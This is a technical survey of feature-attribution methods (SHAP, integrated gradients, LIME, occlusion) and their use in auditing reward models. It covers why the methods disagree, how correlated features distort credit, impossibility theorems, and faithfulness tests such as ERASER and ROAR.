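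Across the tabular models that had gradients, gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. A very simple reward function can produce this split. Suppose the reward is 0.01 per word plus 1 for using a list, and a response has 300 words and a list. Gradient saliency compares the slopes, which are 0.01 per word and 1 for the list, so it ranks the list first. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, which gives 3 for all 300 words and 1 for the list, so it ranks length first. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also rank length first.

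### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half researchers and half from industry. Each person saw five pairs, all for correct high-risk predictions by the COMPAS neural network. In 68 per cent of answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. We can't infer from this how often explanations disagree in practice, because the paper's main text and appendix conflict on how the team picked the pairs.

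When participants saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it came out. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23 per cent, they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

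Choosing an explanation by intuition is particularly bad for an auditor, because the explanation that reveals a flaw will often look wrong. However, when gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, one participant took this as a possible sign of biased data instead of rejecting the explanation.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven followed a personal rule of thumb, such as using whichever package had the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness, which at least tries to assess whether an explanation reflects how the model behaves.

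### Opposite signs without an error

Two methods can even disagree about whether a phrase raises or lowers the reward when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a reward model scores replies to customer complaints, with a = 1 if the reply contains an apology and b = 1 if it offers a solution:

r(a, b) = 3a + 5b − 4ab

A reply scores 0 with neither an apology nor a solution, 3 with only an apology, 5 with only a solution, and 4 with both. The reply being explained contains both, and the baseline contains neither.

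Occlusion gives the apology r(1,1) − r(0,1) = 4 − 5 = −1 and the solution r(1,1) − r(1,0) = 4 − 3 = +1. For the Shapley value, the apology adds 3 if it comes first and −1 if second, which averages to +1. The solution adds 5 if first and 1 if second, which averages to +3. Integrated gradients give the same values, since the integral of 3 − 4t from 0 to 1 is 1 and the integral of 5 − 4t is 3.

So the apology lowers the reward by 1 according to occlusion and raises it by 1 according to Shapley values and integrated gradients. Occlusion compares the reply with a version that omits only the apology, which scores 1 point higher. Shapley values instead divide up the 4 points by which the reply outscores one with neither phrase. The apology's share is the change in reward from adding it, averaged over the orders in which the phrases could be added. Integrated gradients divide up the same 4 points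 but add both phrases gradually and at the same rate.

LIME can give the apology either sign, depending on how it weights the versions of the reply. If the weights fall very quickly with distance, the empty reply hardly counts and LIME gives −1 and +1, like occlusion. If all four versions count equally, it gives +1 and +3, like the Shapley value. In between, the apology gets exactly 0 when a reply with one phrase deleted has a third of the original's weight and the empty reply has a ninth.

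None of these numbers equals the 3 points that the apology earns in a reply with no solution. This matters because training on this reward model would push a policy to add apologies to replies that lack a solution and drop them from replies that have one. With only two phrases, an auditor should report all four rewards. That soon becomes impractical with more features, but the disagreement between methods can still be useful. With two on-or-off features, the gap between occlusion and the Shapley value is exactly half the interaction term, here −2 out of −4. A large gap therefore means that the effect of a phrase depends on what else the response contains.

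### Averaging the methods, or training them to agree

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for combining attributions from several methods, and a few earlier papers do something similar. Averaging conflicting attributions makes sense when they are noisy estimates of one quantity, but the methods in the example measure different quantities. The average of occlusion and the Shapley value is 0 for the apology. An auditor who saw only this average would conclude that the apology doesn't matter, when adding it can raise the reward by 3 points or lower it by 1. The average also depends on which methods are included, and using both gradient saliency and SmoothGrad counts nearly the same calculation twice.

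Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train a neural network to minimise

(1 − λ) · prediction error + λ · disagreement

where disagreement falls as the correlation between two attributions of the same output rises, and λ sets how much agreement counts. The two attributions came from gradient saliency and integrated gradients. On housing data with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between them rose from 87 to 96 per cent on new inputs. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in the training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. The cost in accuracy was modest, at less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity.

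Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that consensus training might make the explanations agree only by making them meaningless, so they added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features for 11.8 per cent of inputs before the training and 9.1 per cent after it. Random rankings would do so for over 98 per cent. This rules out meaningless explanations, but it doesn't test whether the methods pick the right features from among the useful ones.

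The training also made the networks closer to linear, but this doesn't fully explain the agreement, because another technique made networks similarly linear and barely increased agreement. The length-and-list example suggests why, since its reward is perfectly linear and the methods still rank its features differently.

Consensus training has two drawbacks for an audit. It produces a different model, so it can't explain an existing reward model. It also makes agreement useless as evidence, because the developer has selected for it. Disagreement can be a valuable warning. Slack and colleagues' classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both would have noticed a conflict. A dishonest developer might be able to remove that conflict by adding an agreement term to the training, though Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't test this. In their view, agreement makes the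 choice of method matter less but does not make a model more interpretable.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence even when nobody has trained for it, because methods that share an assumption can make the same error. In the earlier example with r = a + 2b + 2ab, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion all gave list form no credit when the baseline was a list, although removing the list from the long response would lower its reward by 3 points. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods use different baselines and alter the input in different ways, since they are then less likely to make the same error.

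### Choosing the method by the question

Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing the method that best serves that purpose. This is the most sensible of the remedies, because much of the conflict comes from methods that measure different things. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed".

But a method can correctly compute what it was designed to compute and still reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour on other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) formalises this. It considers all the functions that the model might be, given what the auditor already knows and the observed output for one input. The explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that also produce the observed explanation rules out some pattern of outputs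 on a random sample of other inputs.

By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. Bending the function in a tiny region around the input can give the gradient there any value without changing the outputs on the sample. Limiting how steep the function can be doesn't help, but limiting how fast its slope can change does, because the bend then has to spread to nearby inputs.

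Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP on decision trees. SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample without changing those outputs, so SHAP is uninformative for such trees, but it becomes informative when depth is limited. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

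These theorems concern tabular data and worst cases. A trained reward model is not an arbitrary function, so the theorems limit what an auditor can guarantee but don't measure how often attributions mislead. Wang and colleagues' manipulated sentiment classifier shows that the worry is not purely theoretical. The positive results are also modest, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of outputs. Günther and colleagues suggest providing evidence of the model's stability along with explanations. For a reward model, that could mean checking that the reward and the attributions change little when someone paraphrases the response.

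### What to fix before the audit

An honest auditor with six methods and several baselines to choose from can find support for many conclusions, and may pick the most intuitive one without noticing. Writing down the question first addresses this, because the question largely determines which baseline and method to use.

| Question about the reward model | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|
| How would the reward change if this response lacked the apology? | the same response, rewritten without it | occlusion |
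| How much of the reward gap between two responses is due to length, and how much to list form? | the lower-scoring response | Shapley value |
| Which small change to the input would raise the reward fastest? | none | gradient saliency |
| Do lists raise the reward for this kind of prompt? | for each response, the same content in prose | occlusion, averaged over many prompts |

The question should also specify the features, since results on the photographs differed greatly between segments and pixels. The choice of baseline needs as much care as the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average baseline changed the sign of most features' attributions, for the same model and input.

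An auditor can still run other methods as a check, provided the plan names the one whose result decides the question. If a second method gives a feature the opposite sign, the auditor should report both results and the question each one answers. A plan like this removes the disagreements that come from mixing up questions. It can't settle how to divide credit between features that nearly always occur together, and the ranking may still change when the developer retrains the model.

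## Correlated features and different models with the same scores

Long responses usually contain more headings and bullet points than short ones. An auditor who asks whether a reward model favours length or formatting therefore has to separate two correlated features. Two versions of Shapley values treat this correlation differently, and a feature can have a nonzero value under one and zero under the other.

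### A reward model that looks only at length

Let L be the length of a response and F its amount of formatting, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.9. The reward model ignores formatting:

r(L, F) = 2L

The response being explained is one standard deviation above average on both features, so L = F = 1. Its reward is 2 and the average reward is 0, so there are 2 points to divide between the two features.

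To compute a Shapley value, the analyst needs v(S), the average reward when only the features in S keep their values. For *marginal* Shapley values, the analyst fills in the other features with values from all responses, while for *conditional* Shapley values, the analyst uses only responses that match the one being explained on the features in S.

| Features that keep their values | Marginal v | Conditional v |
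|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| length only | 2 | 2 |
| formatting only | 0 | 1.8 |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only in the third row. The average length across all responses is 0, so the marginal v is 2 × 0 = 0. Among responses with F = 1, the average length is 0.9, because for bell curves like these it equals the correlation times F. The conditional v is therefore 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

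Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values:

| | Length | Formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2 | ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0 |
| Conditional | ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1 | ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9 |

Both rows add up to 2, but the conditional values give almost half the credit to formatting, which the model never uses. For any correlation ρ, the conditional values are 2 − ρ for length and ρ for formatting, so the credit approaches an even split as ρ approaches 1.

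A response of average length with a lot of formatting (L = 0, F = 1) gives an even stranger result. Its reward is exactly average, yet the conditional values are +0.9 for formatting and −0.9 for length. These values make sense as a description of what an observer could guess, since heavily formatted responses are usually long and so score well, but this one is shorter than its formatting suggests. They are misleading as a description of what the model rewards. A developer who concluded from the +0.9 that the model rewards formatting might penalise formatting and leave the length bias untouched. Even a penalty on the right feature can shift a bias to a correlated one.

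### The dispute over the two versions

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP as the conditional version and approximate it with the marginal one. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal version is the right definition. In their main example, a simpler version of the one above, a function uses one binary feature and ignores an exact copy of it. When both features are 1, the conditional values give each a quarter of a point, while the marginal values give the original half a point and the copy nothing.

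They argue that a function's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world, and that setting one input by hand doesn't change the others. To measure the effect of length, an analyst should therefore fix length and let formatting vary as it does across all responses, which is the marginal calculation. The conditional calculation changes the distribution of length whenever the analyst fixes formatting, and then attributes the result to formatting.

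This seems to contradict a basic property of Shapley values, that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the property still holds, but for the game rather than the model. A player's contributions are differences in v, and under the conditional definition formatting changes v from 0 to 1.8. Janzing and colleagues also warn other researchers not to "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately, and note that SHAP's tool for decision trees has since changed in line with their view.

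Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Marginal values depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. In the example, 95 per cent of real responses with L = 1 have formatting between about 0.03 and 1.77. When the marginal calculation fixes L at 1 and draws formatting from all responses, 55 per cent of the draws fall outside that range.

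These draws can change the attributions a lot. Suppose a second reward model is identical except that it subtracts 4 points from any response whose length exceeds its formatting by more than 1.5. The penalty applies to about 1 in 2,500 real responses, so the two models are almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary use. But with L fixed at 1, the marginal calculation triggers the penalty in 31 per cent of draws. The marginal values for the response with L = F = 1 change from 2 and 0 to about 1.4 and 0.6, while the conditional values stay very close to 1.1 and 0.9. Slack and colleagues deliberately exploited the same weakness to build deceptive classifiers.

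Janzing and colleagues would consider 1.4 and 0.6 correct, because the second model does depend on formatting. Their view is more convincing for a reward model than for a classifier used only on ordinary data. A policy in training may start to write long, plain responses that almost never appear in the preference data, and then the penalty will affect what it learns. However, the marginal calculation gives the same weight to combinations that no policy would produce.

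The conditional version has drawbacks too. It needs a separate distribution for each subset of features, or about a million for 20 features. Kumar and colleagues also show that its results depend on how many redundant features the analyst includes. Suppose the auditor measures formatting twice, by counting formatting symbols and by counting formatted lines, and the two counts always match. Length now comes first in only a third of the orders. It adds 2 in those and 0.2 in the rest, so its conditional value falls from 1.1 to 0.8. The two formatting measures get 0.6 each, which together is more than length gets, even though length is the only feature the model uses. The marginal values would still be 2 for length and 0 for each formatting measure.

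One proposed fix, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If the analyst believes that longer text leads to more formatting, length comes first and gets all 2 points. If the analyst believes that formatting makes responses longer, formatting comes first and gets 1.8. The attribution then depends mostly on an assumption about how people write, which the analyst cannot confirm from the reward model or its scores.

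Conditional values are still useful. In redlining, lenders used neighbourhood as a stand-in for race, and a conditional value can give race credit even if the model has no direct access to it. This may help an auditor who wants to know which kinds of response tend to score well. Marginal values are better for finding out what the model itself responds to, provided the auditor checks how realistic the filled-in responses are. Even then, their guarantee covers only features that the function never uses on any input. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a given prediction, and none to one that is relevant.

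### Equally accurate models with opposite rankings

Even if an auditor uses only marginal values, retraining can change which feature ranks higher, because it can produce an equally accurate model that uses the other feature. Suppose annotators always prefer the response with the larger L + F. A reward model with r = 2L predicts their choice correctly in 93 per cent of random pairs and, by symmetry, so does a model with r = 2F. The two models pick the same winner in 86 per cent of pairs. But for a response with L = F = 1, the marginal values are 2 for length and 0 for formatting in the first model, and the reverse in the second. With conditional values the difference is smaller but the ranking still reverses, with 1.1 for length and 0.9 for formatting in the first model, and 0.9 and 1.1 in the second.

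Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A ranking is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
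- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

By the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if, for some pair of features, training can produce one model in which the first ranks higher and another in which the second does. "Complete" here does not mean that the attributions sum to the output minus the baseline output.

The proof is by contradiction. Call the features j and k, and suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it must rank one feature above the other, say j above k, and because it is stable, it must keep that order for every model. But some model gives k the larger attribution, and a ranking that is faithful to that model must put k above j, which contradicts the first order. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

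This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since one fixed list can't match two models that order the features differently. Caraker and colleagues show that training produces such models when two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training method has no built-in preference between them. Swapping the two features in one trained model then gives another with the same expected error but the opposite ranking, and random choices during training determine which model the developer gets.

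The importance ranking of two correlated features is unstable across models only when the features are about equally important. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another. Two measures of cell nucleus size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks in 48 per cent of comparisons between models, close to the maximum of 50. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped in only 2 per cent. In data from the lender Lending Club, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable ranking.

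### How often rankings change

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They then looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10 per cent of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature mattered more. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. The share was 35 per cent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent among the rest.

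Caraker and colleagues call 68 per cent a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. But so small a sample can also make stable pairs look unstable. They calculate that a pair on which only 5 per cent of models would disagree with the majority still has a 7.5 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. If there were 30 such pairs and they were independent, the chance of at least one exceeding it would be about 90 per cent. This may explain part of the sharp rise among datasets with many features. The survey shows that rankings often change, but the true figure could be lower or higher than 68 per cent.

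Reward models are neural networks, and the evidence suggests that attributions are less stable for neural networks than for decision trees. On the breast cancer data, 87 per cent of all feature pairs were unstable across 20 neural networks, against 37 per cent for XGBoost. To check how much of this was sampling noise in KernelSHAP, Caraker and colleagues ran it 20 times on a single network with different background samples. Only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks.

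They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film reviews and ranked words by how much attention they received from the rest of the sentence. The order was unstable for 14.5 per cent of pairs of neighbouring words, including "not" and "bad". This setup is closer to a reward model, but Caraker and colleagues treat the result as preliminary, partly because attention weights are not SHAP values.

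Their remedy is to average each feature's importance over many independently trained models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversals from 19 to 4 per cent. For the two measures of nucleus size, the order still changed in 30 per cent of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The paper reports no changes at 50, but the team had trained only 50 models for this test, so there was no other 50-model average to compare with. The paper's formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed.

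Averaging attributions across models makes the ranking more stable but produces ties. If two features are equally important on average, their averages converge, and the auditor has to report that neither ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues suggest a statistical test that treats a pair as tied unless the gap between them is large compared with its variation between models. With five interchangeable features, the auditor can't rank any of them above the others, but any such order would have been arbitrary. The method also takes a lot of computing power, since it requires training perhaps 25 reward models to explain one.

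### An auditor with one fixed reward model

A policy usually learns from one particular reward model, and an auditor may have been hired to examine only that one. Averaging over the models r = 2L and r = 2F gives each feature 1 point. This tie is wrong about both models, since the first would train a policy to write longer responses and the second to add more formatting. This auditor loses little by giving up stability, because the job requires a faithful and complete ranking of the actual model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

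Their claims about fairness audits are harder to accept. They consider two correlated features of about equal importance, one a proxy for a protected attribute and the other harmless. They argue that an audit of a single model would be a coin flip, because its result would reflect the training seed and not how much the model really uses the protected attribute. But the theorem assumes that the attributions are faithful, and if they are, the seed changes the audit's conclusion because it changes what the model relies on. Two auditors who examine models trained with different seeds can reach opposite conclusions and each be right about the model they examined.

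Stability matters for any claim about more than one model. If the developer retrains the reward model on the same data, the old feature ranking may no longer apply, and the auditor should repeat the analysis. An auditor who wants to say that a preference dataset teaches models to reward length also needs evidence from several models trained on it. If half of them reward formatting instead, the problem is that the dataset does not separate the two features, and annotating more responses that are long but plain would help more than repeating the attribution.

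### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Caraker and colleagues take each model's attributions as given. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can reveal nothing about how one fixed model would respond to a change in its input.

Take a single feature x that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two models:

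f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x

Models f and g both have an average output of ½, and both output ½ at x = 0.5. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the average output, which is 0 for both models, so their only feature, x, must get an attribution of 0. Yet a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g by the same amount. If x measured the length of a response, using f as the reward would train a policy to write more, and using g would train it to write less. An auditor with only the attributions could not tell the models apart, and might conclude that neither model's output depends on length.

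Models that behave identically near an input can also get different attributions there. If f(x) = x up to x = 0.6 and the output then falls with a slope of −11.5, the average output drops from 0.5 to −0.5, so the attribution at x = 0.5 becomes +1. If the output instead rises with a slope of 13.5 above 0.6, the average becomes 1.5 and the attribution is −1. Both models still match the original near x = 0.5, so all three respond to a small increase in the same way.

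The general proof uses the same trick. Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the input, then change the function farther away until the attribution reaches whatever value they want. They can build two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. Anyone who uses only the attribution to decide which behaviour a model has must treat both models identically.

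They state the result in terms of a test that decides between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the chance that it correctly recognises the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the chance that it correctly recognises the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip scores ½ + ½ = 1, so no test based on these attributions can be sure of doing better than guessing.

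The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attribution method must be complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but do not prove one.
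- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the auditor is asking about. One training example outside that range can be enough.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions with any behaviour of interest near the input and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, and limiting how steep the functions can be does not rescue the attributions.

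The theorem is about what follows when an attribution method is both complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as a proof that these two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem's second condition matters for reward models because it limits which features the theorem covers. The theorem is relevant to length and other measured properties, and to the embeddings that integrated gradients work on, because these all take many values. It doesn't directly cover SHAP values for words that are either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features, but only if they take more than a few values.

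Plain gradients do better at this task. If the change to the feature is small enough, the gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to it, whereas SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail because they depend on distant baselines. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients are uninformative about arbitrary smooth functions, because that finding concerns the model's outputs on other randomly chosen inputs, which a gradient at one point need not constrain. They conjecture more broadly that explanations of single outputs can be useful for every input only if the model is already simple.

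### Tests on trained networks

A theorem about the least favourable model might have little bearing on the models developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 10 networks and picked 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the outputs. They used the attributions to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

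SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data but also failed often, and on images every method was close to guessing. None of the experiments involved language models, and the image features were single pixels, which few auditors would ask about.

Part of the failure on the first task probably occurred because a large positive attribution was taken as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. In the model r = 2L, the marginal value for length is 2L. A response of average length therefore gets 0 and a shorter one gets a negative number, although extra words would raise the reward equally fast for both. The sign shows whether length has put the response above or below the average reward, and it matches the direction of the effect only for responses longer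 than average. This may also be why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with a baseline of minimum values, which no input can fall below.

An auditor who knows that a response is shorter than average could correct for this. The theorem allows for such corrections, because the test may use everything about the input and the baseline. But the auditor can't correct for an unknown bend in the function elsewhere. In practice, people don't always make even the simple correction. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's results.

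### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then measuring it. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, their test tries n random values of that feature within a distance δ of the original and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a threshold ε. It never raises a false alarm for a model whose output doesn't change at all. If the output does change by at least ε somewhere in the range, the chance of detecting it is at least

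1 − (1 − 2ε / (Kδ))ⁿ

where K is the steepest slope the model can have. With K = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, each query has at least a 40 per cent chance of success, so five queries give 92 per cent.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For 10 features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries. That is manageable for a reward model, which needs only one pass through the network per score. It would be infeasible for 300 tokens, so the auditor has to start with a short list of suspected features. The formula also requires a known limit on the slope. Auditors of large neural networks rarely have one, but they can run the test without it.

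Direct queries avoid the problem of dividing credit, because the auditor no longer needs a baseline or an average over orders, but correlated features are still a problem. To make a response 5 per cent longer, the auditor has to add particular words, and those words may also change its formatting, tone or information.

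## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers cannot check an attribution's faithfulness against a known correct attribution. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate it. Researchers instead test whether an attribution behaves as a faithful one should. For example, deleting the top-ranked words should change the model's output, and scrambling the model should change the attribution. These tests sometimes pass unfaithful attributions and fail faithful ones.

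### Why completeness is not a test

Sarpong and Commey point out that completeness is a theorem about the method rather than a hypothesis about a particular model. The attributions would add up exactly even for a network with random weights, so an exact sum is not evidence that they are faithful.

Even a worthless method can produce attributions that add up to the difference in reward between a response and the baseline, so a correct sum doesn't show that the attributions are faithful. Suppose a 300-word response scores 3 points more than the baseline. A method that assigns 0.01 to every word gets the correct sum of 3, regardless of what the reward model responds to.

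### Deleting the top-scored words

The usual test for text is to delete the words with the highest attributions and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two scores that most later work uses. If m is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted,

comprehensiveness = m(full text) − m(text without the top-scored words)

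sufficiency = m(full text) − m(top-scored words alone)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without the important words. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly preserve the prediction. (The name is confusing, since a lower sufficiency score is better.)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency work equally well with a reward margin. Suppose a reward model prefers one response to another by a margin of 3.0. The auditor deletes the top-scored fifth of the words from the preferred response, and the margin falls to 1.2, so comprehensiveness is 1.8. Keeping only that fifth gives a margin of 2.4, so sufficiency is 0.6. Deleting a *random* fifth instead lowers the margin by 1.5, so the attribution beats chance by only 0.3, even though the words it selected seem to account for most of the margin. Most of the 1.8 comes from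 deleting a fifth of the words, whichever they are. The sufficiency score needs the same control, with a random fifth of the words kept.

DeYoung and colleagues included such a control. They averaged each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so that the result would not depend on a single cut-off, and scored random rankings the same way. The table gives their results for three datasets.

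| Dataset | Score | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | comprehensiveness | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | sufficiency | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking | comprehensiveness | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Fact-checking | sufficiency | 0.014 | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs | comprehensiveness | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
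| Sentence pairs | sufficiency | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of medical articles averaging 4,761 tokens, where LIME scored 0.006 and a random ranking scored −0.001, though the classifier was also poor. LIME's lead on the fact-checking texts is mildly encouraging for reward models, because those texts average 327 tokens, about the length of a chatbot's answer. Gradients beat chance by much less than LIME did on these texts, and their sufficiency was slightly worse than that of random words.

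The benchmark also shows why agreement with human annotators is a bad substitute for these tests. On the film reviews, attention weights matched the passages annotators had marked as evidence better than LIME did, but deleting the words LIME picked out hurt the prediction more.

The test favours LIME, however, because it measures the effect of removing words, which is what LIME estimates. If the model reacts strangely to missing words, LIME will predict that reaction and score well. Passing the test therefore shows that the attribution describes the model's behaviour on damaged text, which may differ from its behaviour on real responses.

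Another weakness is that reward scales vary between models, so a raw comprehensiveness of 1.8 means little in a comparison between them. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) addresses this by dividing comprehensiveness by the loss from deleting everything. If deleting the whole preferred response would take the margin from 3.0 to −1.0, a loss of 4, the attribution in the example scores 1.8/4 = 0.45 and random deletion scores 1.5/4 = 0.375.

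Both scores also ignore the sizes of the attributions. Two methods that pick the same words get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the credit to a single word and the other spreads it evenly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes softer versions that perturb words partially and account for each word's importance. Rankings are also fragile when many words have similar attributions. A method in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) produces dense attributions of this kind. The paper attributes the method's weaker results to small errors that swap the order of words, which may be right but is also a convenient explanation.

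### Removing features and retraining the model

Deletion can itself greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new classifier on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

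In the ROAR test (short for "remove and retrain"), the researcher computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method is good, the replaced pixels carried the information the network needs, so even the retrained network does badly. Hooker and colleagues, who devised the test, trained five networks for each method at each of several levels of removal.

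The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Removing the 12 uninformative features first still quickly lowered the original model's accuracy, so a ranking that put those features on top looked good even though it was the worst possible. When the model was retrained after features were removed, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

On photographs, the standard methods of plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking at finding informative pixels, and were usually worse. They also failed to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise found that integrated gradients did poorly in ROAR on small images, despite satisfying completeness. The two best methods add noise to the image many times and combine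 the resulting gradients, one by squaring them and the other by taking their variance.

ROAR avoids off-distribution inputs, but it tests a different model from the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence that the removed features were uninformative. For example, the earlier reward model r = 2L depends only on length and predicts 93 per cent of annotators' choices, in data where formatting F is an equally good predictor. A faithful attribution assigns the whole reward to length. But if the developer removes length from the data and retrains, the new model can use formatting and still get 93 per cent right. Accuracy doesn't drop, so ROAR would make the correct attribution look useless. Removing more features would eventually reveal the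 problem, because accuracy would fall once formatting was gone too.

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) can also give a better score to an attribution map that is no more informative about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about it. Yet two kinds of blurring improved the average ROAR score, one in 74 of 81 comparisons and the other in 76. This is probably because the test removes whole patches when given a blurred map, and patches are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, with no attribution map involved, the retrained network was 71 per cent accurate after half the pixels were deleted at random, but 28 per cent accurate after one random rectangle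 of the same area was deleted.

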